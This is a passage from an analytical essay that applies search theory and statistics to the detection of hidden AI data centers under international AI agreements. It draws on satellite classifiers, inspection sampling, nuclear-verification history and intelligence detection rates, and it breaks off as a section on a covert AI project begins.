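These results are consistent with a sharp drop in recognition, but they don't show that the drop occurs at 10 MW. The sample contained no facilities between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it is unknown whether the classifier would have recognized one of 5 MW. The classifier missed all four small facilities, but that doesn't show it would miss every small facility. If it could recognize half of them, it would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time.

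The perfect score above 10 MW needs similar care. Let q be the true miss rate for large facilities. The chance of no misses in n independent tests is (1 − q)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%, which is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n, this is close to 3/n.

| Tests without a miss | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
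| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

If the test included 20 large facilities, a classifier that misses one in seven on average would still get a perfect score about 5% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten report the 100% success rate but not the number of facilities tested, so readers can't tell which row of the table applies. They acknowledge that one analysis is enough to show that detection is possible at 10 MW, but not to establish how small a detectable facility can be.

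The upper limit also holds only if the test facilities are a random sample of those the searcher wants to find. Clymer's test facilities were not hidden, so even three hundred successes would place no limit on the miss rate for disguised facilities.

A planner would also need the false alarm rate. A classifier that finds 95% of large data centers but wrongly flags 1% of other buildings would produce 10,000 false alarms for every million of those buildings. The Federation of American Scientists study describes automated detection as still mostly conceptual, because it would require large amounts of training imagery and a systematic way to distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings. Clymer's result suggests that this is too pessimistic for recognizing large, undisguised sites, but the study's doubts still apply to scanning an entire country.

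Koopmanschap and Barten don't think searchers can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents when the owner actively conceals them, although they think sites at the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide. They base this judgment on how the signatures arise, and say it is very uncertain. A planner therefore has no measured r for concealed facilities of any size, and can at best calculate P for several assumed values of r and see whether the decision depends on which value is used.

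### Why Epoch AI's coverage is not a detection probability

Epoch AI publishes a catalogue of large AI data centers and estimates the share of the world's AI computing that they contain. This share is not necessarily a measurement of P.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced the catalogue with 13 American sites. They held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had delivered, which Epoch AI put at about 15%. By late November 2026 the catalogue listed 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of computing power. Epoch AI estimates the catalogue's share at 46% for December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

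Epoch AI's team learns of most sites in its catalogue from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, not from a systematic search of satellite images. It then uses images and permits to find each site's exact location and estimate its size. The New York Times first alerted the team to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. After reading that some were in Madison County, the team looked through images of the area, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings from a known Amazon site in Indiana. In search theory terms, the news had concentrated the location distribution in one county before the team looked at any images, an advantage searchers would lack if a data center were a well-kept secret.

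The images do occasionally lead to a discovery. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, the team came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites. But these were also large, undisguised buildings, and the team already had a reason to look there.

The team also gives priority to the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that began operating before 2024, so a data center may be missing because nobody tried to add it. The share tripled in about a year, presumably mainly because the catalogue grew from 13 sites to 96 rather than because satellites became better at revealing data centers.

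Finally, the share measures computing capacity, whereas r concerns facilities. Suppose a country has one data center with 500,000 H100-equivalents and 99 with 5,000 each (invented figures). A catalogue containing only the largest would cover just over half the computing capacity but 1% of the facilities. As a value for r, 46% could be too low for a thorough search for undisguised sites above 100 MW, which might find nearly all of them, and too high for a search for small or disguised sites, which might find almost none.

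Press coverage has added to the confusion. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* correctly quoted the original 15% as the share of delivered AI computing in Epoch AI's catalogue, but TechSpot reported it as the share in a "hidden subset" of facilities too obscure for anyone to have mentioned. That would mean the catalogue covered about 85% of the world's AI computing instead of about 15%.

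### Sites under water

A data center under water or under ground has no roof for a satellite to photograph. Searchers then depend heavily on seeing its construction.

The underwater data centers built so far are small. Microsoft's Project Natick kept a sealed steel capsule with 864 servers, using 240 kilowatts, on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and Highlander operates commercial capsules off the Chinese island of Hainan. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would need 150 to 200 MW and perhaps 75 to 100 capsules. Each capsule would use 2 MW, more than any independently verified capsule has used. Satellites with ordinary cameras or radar could not detect the capsules at the depths of about 35 meters used today.

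The heat is also hard to detect. If a current of speed v carries water across a cluster of width w, and the heat mixes through a depth h, the water warms by

ΔT = Q/(Cvwh),

where Q is the heat output and C is the heat capacity of a cubic meter of seawater, about 4 million joules per degree. For 200 MW, a width of 100 meters and a mixing depth of 10 meters, a current of 0.17 meters per second keeps the warming down to 0.3 °C. The temperature of the sea surface varies naturally by about that much, and coastal currents are usually faster. In a calm lake, by contrast, Teague and colleagues estimate a rise of about 0.7 °C, or 2.4 °C in summer when only the upper layer of water mixes. Infrared satellites might therefore rule out still, shallow water, but not the open coast.

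Listening is a little more promising. The transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating microphone could pick this up from 5 to 20 km away. The older idea of a sensor with a range applies more directly to microphones than to satellites. If every potential site lay close to the line of microphones, covering 1,000 km of coast would take between 25 and 100 of them. Most would probably have to be inside the other country's territorial waters, so the agreement would need to allow them. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so recognizing a data center would again be difficult. Confirming that the source was a data center would probably require a sonar survey of the seabed.

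Construction is much more conspicuous. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables such a cluster needs. These ships carry transponders that broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot a ship whose transponder is off. Ordinary satellite images can show unusual activity at the few shipyards able to build the capsules. Watching a few dozen ships and yards is much easier than watching every coastline. But the ships would attract no particular attention if the owner laid the cable before monitoring began or passed the work off as an ordinary commercial project.

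Maintenance might provide a second opportunity to detect an underwater cluster. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, 419 unexpected interruptions occurred in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Some would need a person to unplug, clean or replace a part, and visits to the capsules would leave a recurring trace at the surface. The land-based rate may be too high for an underwater cluster, because servers in the Natick capsule failed about one eighth as often as equivalent servers on land. Teague and colleagues reply that a sealed capsule does not protect the optical network links in the same way. An owner could avoid most repairs by installing enough spare equipment, at considerable cost. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state could probably conceal an underwater cluster once it was running,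 but that verifiers who watched the ships and yards would be much more likely to catch it during construction or maintenance.

### Sites under ground

Teague and colleagues consider underground sites more likely than underwater ones to be used to evade an agreement, because technicians can walk in and repair the equipment. Mines and excavated cavities also provide an innocent explanation for the construction. In the formula for construction, the chance of a usable image during the work may be close to 1, since excavation takes time and happens partly in the open. The chance that analysts recognize the purpose of the work could still be low, because the site would look like an ordinary mine.

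Governments already use geophysical methods to detect underground construction, and Scher and Thiergart suggest applying them to data centers. Sensors can pick up vibrations from underground compressors and fans, but they have to be near the suspected site, so Koopmanschap and Barten call the approach a tool for confirming a suspicion rather than for searching. The sensors' range might be large enough to check one mine, but not to survey a mining district. Even when sensors are close, the owner may be able to damp the vibrations.

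Teague and colleagues regard an ordinary industrial building as the easiest place to hide a data center. The equipment can arrive in normal shipments, the staff attract no notice, and there may be little construction to see. Satellite images are likely to provide, at most, a reason to list such a building as a candidate site, and someone then has to go inside.

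## Searching a list of buildings by inspection

Inspectors start with a list of N sites, either buildings or plots, that might hold a hidden data center. Their search effort is n, the number of visits they make. In the formula for coverage, N replaces the region's area, n replaces track length, and sweep width is replaced by d, the probability that one visit to the right site finds the data center.

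### Distinct visits and repeated visits

Suppose one hidden facility is equally likely to be at any of the N sites. If inspectors visit n different sites, the facility is among them with probability n/N, and they then find it with probability d. So

P = nd/N.

In an invented example, a hidden data center is equally likely to be at any of 1,000 listed sites, and a visit to the right site detects it with probability d = 0.9. Visiting 100 different sites gives a probability P of 0.09 of finding it, and visiting all 1,000 gives 0.90. P rises in proportion to the number of sites visited because no visit repeats an earlier one.

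Now suppose each visit goes to a site picked at random from the whole list, including those already visited. A single visit succeeds with probability d/N, so for a long list

P = 1 − (1 − d/N)ⁿ ≈ 1 − exp(−nd/N).

This is the random search law with coverage nd/N. After 1,000 random visits, P is only 0.59, because the inspectors have not visited about 37% of the buildings. Reaching 0.90 would take about 2,560 visits.

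Inspectors who keep records have no reason to choose sites this way, but the exponential law can still apply if the chips move. An owner might move them to a building the inspectors have already checked. If the owner did this often, and picked the buildings at random, inspectors would learn nothing from earlier visits about where the chips are now. Large data centers are hard to move because the new site needs its own power supply and cooling, but a hundred chips fit in a shipping container. The pace of inspection also matters, since ten teams making two visits a week each would need about a year to get through the 1,000 sites.

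### Visiting the likeliest sites first

Inspectors can use satellite data or electricity records to rank the list before they travel. If the facility is among the 100 top-ranked sites with probability 0.7, the first 100 visits give a P of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, seven times as much as 100 visits to sites chosen at random. The other 900 visits would add only 0.27.

If those first 100 visits find nothing, it may be better to repeat them than to move down the list. Before the search begins, the chance that a second visit to a given top site will succeed is 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.9/100 = 0.00063, compared with 0.3 × 0.9/900 = 0.0003 for a first visit to one of the other 900. But this comparison assumes a second visit is independent of the first. If inspectors miss one facility in ten because they would never look behind a certain kind of wall, repeat visits will find nothing and moving down the list is better.

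### Sampling a declared inventory

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, has a similar problem inside declared facilities. An operator declares N items, such as sealed containers of uranium, and inspectors have time to measure only n of them. If D items are defective, for example because the operator has emptied them, the inspectors want a sample large enough to include at least one defective item.

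A given defective item escapes a random sample with probability 1 − n/N. When D is small compared with N, the items escape almost independently, so all of them escape with probability (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β, the chance of a miss that the inspectors are willing to accept, gives the sample size:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/D)).

For 1,000 items and a β of 5%, the results are as follows.

| Defective items | Items to check |
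|---|---|
| 1 | 950 |
| 5 | about 450 |
| 10 | about 260 |
| 50 | about 58 |

The formula works well for declared inventories because the declaration fixes N and a worthwhile theft involves many items. If a bomb needs the contents of 50 containers, the operator has to empty at least 50, and 58 measurements are enough. Similarly, if a data center declares 100,000 AI chips and the smallest violation worth catching is the removal of 1,000, checking about 300 chips at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

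Inspectors looking for undeclared sites have to compile the list themselves, and D may be 1, because an owner can put everything in one building. They would then need to visit 950 of the 1,000 sites for a 95% chance of finding that building, even if every visit to the right building succeeded. If such a visit succeeds with probability d = 0.9, n/N in the derivation becomes nd/N, and visiting all 1,000 sites still leaves a 10% chance of a miss.

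However carefully inspectors sample a declared store, they learn nothing about buildings outside the declaration. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that an early IAEA system focused on declared nuclear facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Other countries discovered the secret weapons programs, or the owners abandoned them, before any produced a weapon, but Iraq came close despite inspections. A background paper by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) adds that before the 1991 Gulf War the IAEA had neither the political backing nor the resources to look for secret sites.

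### How long the list would be

A hidden AI data center may be a known, ordinary data center whose owner has not declared the AI chips inside. Pilz and Heim (2023) point out in *Compute at Scale* that AI clusters are hard to tell from general-purpose ones without knowing the hardware, since both occupy similar buildings. A count of data centers is therefore a reasonable first estimate of N.

Pilz and Heim added up the sites that big technology companies reported and checked the total against the industry's power consumption. They arrived at about 140 data centers above 100 MW, and from that figure estimated another 400 or so between 10 and 100 MW. The table also gives, for each list, the chance that 100 visits would find one hidden facility, with d again set at 0.9. The ranges in the first, second and last rows are 70% confidence intervals.

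| Smallest size of concern | Data centers worldwide in 2023 | P from 100 distinct visits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | about 140 (110 to 225) | 0.64 |
| 10 MW | about 540 (335 to 1,325) | 0.17 |
| 1 MW | between 1,325 and 30,000 | 0.003 to 0.07 |
| 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | 0.003 to 0.009 |

Nobody had counted the sites above 1 MW, so Koopmanschap and Barten could only say that the number lies between the counts for 10 MW and 0.1 MW. The list for a single country would be shorter. Pilz and Heim put about 20% of data centers in China. If that share is the same at every size, China would have roughly 110 above 10 MW and 2,000 to 6,000 above 0.1 MW. Pilz and Heim expect they missed many Chinese sites.

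These numbers predate most of the AI building boom. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* counts large data centers run by the biggest cloud and internet companies at the end of 2024. The firm expected 130 to 140 more each year, which would bring the total to about 1,400 by the end of 2026. Its total can't be compared directly with the earlier figure of 540 because it classifies sites by operator rather than by power. Based on this forecast, a list of large sites would grow by roughly 12% a year, more slowly than computing capacity, because new data centers are bigger than old ones.

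How large a data center must be to matter depends on the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten compare several proposals. Anthony Aguirre's would prohibit computing above 10²⁰ operations per second, and one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues sets the limit at 10¹⁹. By Epoch AI's conversion, these limits are about 50,000 and 5,000 H100-equivalents, or 50 MW and 5 MW under the 2024 rule of 1 kilowatt each. The lower limit would at least double the list of buildings, and more efficient chips would lengthen it further.

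If the owner may have used a warehouse or a factory instead of a known data center, N could be tens of thousands even for a 10 MW facility. A list that long is useful only after screening.

Splitting a hidden project into smaller sites helps its owner less than the table suggests, because D rises along with N. Suppose the owner hides 100,000 H100-equivalents among known data centers, and inspectors always detect the chips when they visit the right building. If all the chips are in one 100 MW site, inspectors need about 133 visits for a 95% chance of finding it. If the chips are split among ten 10 MW sites, inspectors need about 140 visits for the same chance of finding at least one. With a hundred 1 MW sites, they need between 40 and 890 visits, depending on the true length of the list. Finding one site is enough to prove a violation, although one of the hundred sites would hold only 1% of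 the chips.

### What lowers the chance of success on a visit

The value of 0.9 used for d so far is optimistic. A visit succeeds only if the inspectors get in, the chips are still there and the inspectors find the right room. Suppose the probabilities of these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 (invented figures), each given that the earlier conditions hold. Then d is their product, 0.50, and visiting every site on the list gives a P of 0.50.

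*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists data center inspections among the methods that need the approval of the suspected country. Even a country that complies with the agreement may be reluctant to let inspectors in. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs, so inspectors who check its use could also learn where the country's computing bottlenecks are.

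Baker is more optimistic, because countries have accepted comparable intrusion before. Nearly all of them disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. He thinks methods of checking chips without exposing data would reduce the remaining concerns to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed.

An agreement can also set consequences for refusing an inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the parties could presume a violation when a country refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or make refusal itself a violation. But owners with nothing to hide may also refuse. If 2% of innocent owners on a list of 1,000 turn inspectors away, there will be about 20 refusals, at most one of which comes from the hidden data center.

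A long gap between the request and the visit gives an owner time to remove the chips. The effect on d depends on how the notice period compares with the time needed to empty the building. One day's notice may hardly matter for 10,000 chips but could be enough to empty a single container. Heavy power and cooling equipment would take longer to remove, so a late visit may still produce evidence. However, an empty hall with a large electricity supply doesn't prove that AI chips were ever there.

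An extra room of chips at a declared data center would be hard to notice from outside, because the site already has the substations, generators and cooling that would look suspicious elsewhere. Inspectors could also easily miss the room if they compared the site's total power use with its declared hardware. A room with 1,000 H100-equivalents would add about 1% to the demand of a 100 MW site, while Pilz and Heim report that cooling and other supporting equipment take anywhere from 10% to 40% of a data center's power. To find the room, inspectors would need meters on the computing hardware itself or permission to walk through every room.

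Shared buildings make inspection harder. Between 30% and 50% of the world's computer hardware sits in "colocation" data centers, where a landlord provides power and cooling for many customers' machines. One address on the list may hold machines from dozens of owners, and a visit that covers only one owner's machines has a low d for the building as a whole.

Nuclear inspectors can use swipe sampling to help detect hidden rooms. Since the 1990s, the IAEA has wiped surfaces inside facilities and tested the cloths for traces of nuclear material. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* (2021) describes the method as very effective, inexpensive and mature. Data center inspectors lack this tool because AI chips leave no telltale dust.

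### Facilities missing from the list

The formulas so far assume that the facility is on the list. If the probability of this is q, then

P = qnd/N.

If q is 0.8 and d is 0.9, visiting every site once gives a P of 0.72. Repeat visits to the same buildings can raise P to at most 0.8.

Adding sites to the list raises both q and N. If inspectors have time to visit every site, a longer list can only help. If they don't have time and choose sites at random, the additions are worthwhile only if they are, on average, at least as likely to hold the facility as the sites already listed. Inspectors who rank their sites avoid this problem by putting doubtful additions at the bottom.

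An inspectorate could test its screening rules by checking how many known data centers they would have put on the list, but the result would overstate how well the rules find disguised facilities. Sales records are also incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million AI chips to an owning company. Of these, 1.12 million are attributed to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. A list of every building belonging to a known chip owner would omit any facility run by an unknown owner.

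According to Baker, the IAEA looks for secret nuclear sites using voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies and its own limited information, and investigates once it has identified a suspect site. It doesn't work through a long list of buildings, so in the notation used here, N is very small and the outcome depends almost entirely on q.

### Searching an area for a tracer

Nuclear experts have also studied a method that needs no list. In wide-area environmental sampling, inspectors collect air, water, soil or vegetation at many places in a region and test the samples for traces of undeclared nuclear work. The IAEA and six member countries examined the idea for three years in the late 1990s and published their report, STR-321, in 1999. According to the Federal Foreign Office publication, the study found that air sampling had the highest probability of detection per sample. Plutonium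 separation would be easier to detect than most other activities, and uranium enrichment by centrifuge would be the hardest. A network of samplers could be very expensive, depending on the region, the type of facility, and the detection and false alarm rates inspectors would accept.

The main tracer for plutonium separation is krypton-85, a radioactive gas that escapes when a plant takes apart spent reactor fuel. It is technically difficult to capture, and its half-life of 10.7 years allows it to travel a long way. Schoeppner, Glaser and Walker (2015), in *Detecting clandestine plutonium separation activities with krypton-85*, simulated a fictitious plant in South America. Its gas raised the local concentration noticeably, by their standard of at least 10% above the background, over an area a of 175,000 km². The Earth's land area A is 149 million km². If inspectors take n samples at random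 places and times, the chance that at least one falls in the affected area is

P = 1 − (1 − a/A)ⁿ.

This is the formula for random visits to a list, with a/A in place of d/N. It gives a probability of 0.11 for 100 samples and 0.69 for 1,000. If the inspectors already knew that the affected area lay entirely within South America (17.8 million km²), 100 samples would give about 0.63.

These results are for favorable conditions. Emissions from existing plants nearby masked the gas from a second fictitious plant, in central France, and strong winds hid a third, on the Great Plains of North America. Schoeppner and colleagues estimate that on 40% of the world's land, recent emissions from known plants would make detection much harder. The area a also changes from day to day. *A performance estimate for the detection of undeclared nuclear-fuel reprocessing* found that the weather affected the detection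 rate most.

Cost has remained an obstacle. *Present and future potential of krypton-85 for the detection of clandestine reprocessing* concludes that a fixed network of stations seems too expensive, and recommends mobile sampling at random locations instead. As of 2021, the IAEA was not using wide-area sampling and would need approval from its Board of Governors to start. *Screening of Potential Sites for Undeclared Nuclear Facilities* responds to the "exorbitant costs" of monitoring large areas by screening for likely sites first, so inspectors again have a list to search.

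A data center emits nothing comparable to krypton-85. Its main emission is heat, which every building gives off and air dilutes quickly. Suppose a 5-meter-per-second wind carries away the heat from a 10 MW facility in a stream 100 meters wide and 50 meters high. Warming a cubic meter of air by one degree Celsius takes about 1,200 joules, so the stream would be only about 0.3 °C warmer than its surroundings, and it would cool further as it spread. An air sample would contain no marker to distinguish this heat from another building's. Noise, vibration and electromagnetic emissions are detectable only from nearby.

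Network traffic travels farther, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that the distinctive traffic of AI training stays on the cluster's internal network. The traffic that leaves the building is modest and intermittent, and an owner could eliminate it. An agreement could create an artificial tracer by requiring chips to report their locations, a method Wasil and colleagues discuss. This would help find chips made after the rule took effect, but not older chips that lack the feature.

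### Inspection quotas

Without a tracer, the search depends on visits, and the two sides have to agree on how many to allow. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this question in early 1963 while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so someone would have to inspect suspicious sites. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three inspections a year, while Washington was asking for seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty the government was willing to accept rather than a technical calculation, and inspections also gave the other side opportunities for spying. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban, partly because of this disagreement, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

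In search theory terms, the two governments were negotiating n, the number of inspections. Suppose there were 100 ambiguous tremors a year (an invented figure), one of them was an illegal test, and an inspection of the right site always found the evidence. Three random inspections would catch the test with probability 0.03, and seven with probability 0.07. If a country carried out ten tests in the year, the probability of catching at least one would be 0.26 with three inspections and 0.52 with seven. Better seismology could have mattered more than the quota. If experts could narrow the 100 tremors to ten, with a 0.7 chance that a single illegal test was among them, three inspections would catch it with probability 0.21, three times the probability with seven random inspections.

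A quota is more useful for data centers in one respect, because a building stays in place and visits from successive years add up. Even so, seven visits a year would take more than 14 years to cover the top 100 sites in the earlier example. A government negotiating such a quota might do better to trade a few visits for electricity records or other data that shorten the list. Daley warns that an adversary could combine this kind of data with satellite images and hiring records to work out how fast a country can mobilize its computing.

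## Intelligence collection treated as a rate of detection

Inspectors who can make only a few visits need a source to tell them where to go, such as an engineer who worked on the project, a customs official who noticed an odd order for chillers, or an intelligence agency that intercepts phone calls. Sweep width applies only when the chance of detection depends on how close the searcher passes to the target, so none of these sources has one. An accountant a thousand kilometers from a hidden data center may know what it is even if the farmer next door doesn't.

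Intelligence collection has no track length L or area A to put into the random search law. An antenna has a range, but an agency may also pick up the project's messages from a server in another country. Procurement records cover a whole country's purchases at once, and a whistleblower isn't searching.

### The detection rate

What survives of the theory is its treatment of time. Let λ(t) be the detection rate, here the probability per year that someone exposes a hidden data center that nobody has exposed so far. (The price of effort in the allocation problem has the same symbol but is a different quantity.) The probability that the secret is out by time T has the same form as a lookout's chance of noticing a passing ship:

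P(T) = 1 − exp(−∫λ dt),

where the integral runs from the start of the project to time T. Koopman could derive the lookout's rate from the geometry of the wake. Nobody has a similar derivation for whether an engineer will talk.

Suppose a hidden data center has a 25% chance of being detected in each year it remains secret. It stays secret for three years with probability 0.75³ = 0.42, so P, the probability of detection within that time, is 0.58. The corresponding detection rate is −ln 0.75, or about 0.29 per year. Half of such projects would be detected within 2.4 years, and about 6% would still be secret after ten.

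The formula can fit almost any pattern of discoveries because λ(t) can vary freely over time, so it predicts nothing until someone specifies λ. A constant λ is convenient but can mislead. Suppose the rate is 0.5 per year during one year of construction, when outside workers come and go, and 0.1 per year afterward. Over five years the integral is 0.5 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.9, and P is 0.59. A constant rate of 0.18 gives the same P over those five years. But if investigators start only after the building is finished, P over their first four years is 0.33, whereas the constant rate would give 0.51.

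### What the rate depends on

The detection rate λ rises with the number of people who know the secret. As an invented example, if 500 people know what the building is for, and each independently has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of revealing it, then λ is 0.25 per year and the probability of detection P over three years is 0.53.

Purchases differ from people because each one happens only once. If the project places 40 traceable orders, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of revealing it, the orders add 0.2 to the integral whether the owner spreads them over one year or three. Together with the 500 people, they raise the three-year P to 0.61. Adding the two contributions assumes that the sources fail independently, but a careful owner would try to make them fail together.

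Real purchases leave traces. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that traders had diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, or about 450 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. An investigator could therefore find many such shipments and still have traced far fewer chips than a large data center uses.

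Doubling the number of people on a project need not double λ. If the extra workers believe they are building a warehouse, they have little to reveal. A project's owner can also screen the staff and tell each person only what the job requires. Koopmanschap and Barten expect smaller facilities to leave fewer traces, since they employ fewer people and attract less public attention. This suggests that λ rises with facility size, but it doesn't show how fast.

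The effect of the searcher's own effort is even less certain. Suppose an agency spends 10 units of effort a year, achieves a λ of 0.20, which gives a three-year P of 0.45, and is considering doubling its budget.

| How λ responds to effort | New λ | New three-year P |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| As the square root | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Not at all, because informants come forward unprompted | 0.20 | 0.45 |

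If λ rose in proportion to effort, the random search law would apply again, with effort times time in place of track length, and so would Koopman's rule for dividing effort. But the agency has no evidence to show which row is right. A recruiter may spend years cultivating people who know nothing useful before meeting someone who knows a great deal. Successes are also too rare, and come too long after the spending, for the agency to fit a curve to its own records.

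Without that curve, a planner cannot apply the allocation theorem, which requires the slope of every detection function. A government can roughly estimate how much another hundred site visits would add to P, but it has no comparable estimate for another hundred intelligence officers.

Proposals for AI agreements rely on these sources anyway. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five include protection for whistleblowers and four include human intelligence and interviews. Only two include cyber or signals intelligence, and two would monitor where AI researchers work. Koopmanschap and Barten say it is hard to estimate from public information what intelligence agencies could achieve by combining every method.

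### Discovery dates of secret nuclear facilities

Undeclared nuclear facilities are the closest thing to data on the detection rate λ. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) counts four clear secret programs that other countries have uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Estimating λ requires knowing when each facility started and when others discovered it. The table gives approximate public dates for four well-known facilities.

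| Facility | Construction began | Became public | How | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran (uranium enrichment) | about 2000 | August 2002 | An Iranian opposition group announced it | 2 years |
| Fordow, Iran (uranium enrichment) | about 2006 | September 2009 | Iran told the IAEA, and Western leaders announced it days later | 3 years |
| Al-Kibar, Syria (reactor) | about 2001 | September 2007 | Israel bombed it after obtaining photographs of the inside | 6 years |
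| Yongbyon, North Korea (uranium enrichment) | about 2009 | November 2010 | North Korea showed it to visiting American scientists | 1.5 years |

The average delay is 3.1 years, and its reciprocal suggests a rate of about 0.32 per year. This estimate is fragile because the start dates are rough, and Iran gave a later one for Fordow. Western intelligence agencies were also watching Fordow before the announcement, so the true delay there was shorter. Yongbyon's owner revealed the plant by choice. If we count its 1.5 years of secrecy as time without a detection, there are three detections in 12.5 years, and the rate falls to 0.24 per year.

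The four delays are also weak evidence about whether λ is constant, because almost any smooth curve would fit four points and the facilities differ in size, country and purpose. The al-Kibar reactor took twice as long to be discovered as Fordow, but chance could easily produce that difference even if both had the same detection rate.

### The bias from counting only discoveries

A more serious problem is that the table contains only facilities that somebody knows about. Suppose that many facilities all started eight years ago, each with a true detection rate of 0.20 per year. If we could wait long enough to see them all discovered, the average delay would be 1/0.20 = 5 years. After eight years, only 80% have come to light. Their average delay is

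1/λ − T e^(−λT)/(1 − e^(−λT)) = 5 − 2.0 = 3.0 years.

An analyst who took the reciprocal of the average of these delays (2.98 before rounding) would estimate a rate of 0.34. But that average leaves out the slowest discoveries, because they haven't happened yet.

The mistake matters most when a search has found nothing. Using a rate of 0.34, an analyst would give an existing facility only a 7% chance of staying secret for eight years. At the true rate of 0.20, the chance is 20%, so the analyst would be too confident that a hidden facility would have been detected.

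The correct estimate of the detection rate divides the number of discoveries by all the years of secrecy, including those of facilities that are still secret. In a group of ten such facilities, the eight discovered ones contribute about 24 years and the other two contribute 16, so the estimate is 8/40 = 0.20 per year. This method works well in medicine, where researchers know which patients have not yet fallen ill, but applying it to hidden facilities would require knowing how many remain undiscovered.

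Another option is to set the formula for the average delay equal to the observed 3.0 years and solve for the rate. With a large sample, this gives the right answer if the rate is constant and the length of the window is known. With only four discoveries, the average delay has a standard error of about 1.1 years. An average of 2.0 years would imply a rate of 0.45, while an average of 4.0 years would imply a rate close to zero.

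Success records have the same weakness. Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems detected every known attempt at a serious violation. But there were at most a few such attempts, and a violation that nobody noticed would not appear in the record. Even if three attempts were a random sample of all violations, detecting all three would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 63% (the 95% upper confidence limit).

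Chip smuggling shows how large the missing part can be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and investigative reporting that smugglers had sent nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, in violation of US export controls. Its median estimate of the true total is 660,000, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The public cases cover a little under half of the smuggling at the median estimate, but across the interval they could cover less than a fifth or almost all of it. These estimates are for smuggled chips rather than hidden buildings, but treating the public cases as the whole would be the same error the analyst made above.

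### Simulated nuclear programs

Allison and Herzog simulate how often states might start secret nuclear weapons programs without anyone detecting them. One index, starting at 20, represents technology that helps a state hide a program, and another, starting at 50, represents technology that helps others detect it. The probability of detection depends on the gap between the two and never falls below 10%. Their λ, set at 0.05 per year, is the rate at which states attempt secret programs, not the rate at which others discover them. If R is the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years, the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−R).

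The table gives this chance for three speeds of progress in concealment. The last column assumes a "moonshot," meaning three large improvements in detection within six years.

| Concealment index initially doubles about every | Chance of an undetected attempt, ordinary upgrades | Same, with the moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 0.16 | less than 0.01 |
| 25 months | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 7 months | 0.33 | 0.32 |

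Better detection almost eliminates the risk when concealment improves slowly but barely changes it when AI makes concealment improve very fast. If states also respond to weak detection by attempting more programs, the chance in the last row rises to 0.76 with ordinary upgrades and 0.59 with the moonshot.

Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure the problem rather than a forecast, and its numbers can't supply a detection rate for data centers. They chose the slope of the detection formula to match the IAEA's target of about 90% for significant diversions of nuclear material, yet at the starting gap of 30 points the formula gives more than 99.99%. The model also gives each attempt a single chance of detection, set by the technology at the time, so a program that lasts ten years is no more likely to be detected than one that lasts a year, whereas in the detection rate model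 the chance of detection grows with the program's duration.

The attempt rate of 0.05 may be too low because it is based partly on a count of discovered programs. Leaving out two programs that began before 1991, Allison and Herzog count two uncovered in 34 years, or about 0.06 per year. If half of all secret programs go undiscovered, the true rate of attempts is twice as high.

### Estimates for a covert AI project

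The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, has published estimates for AI itself. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. A supplement considers whether China could cheat.

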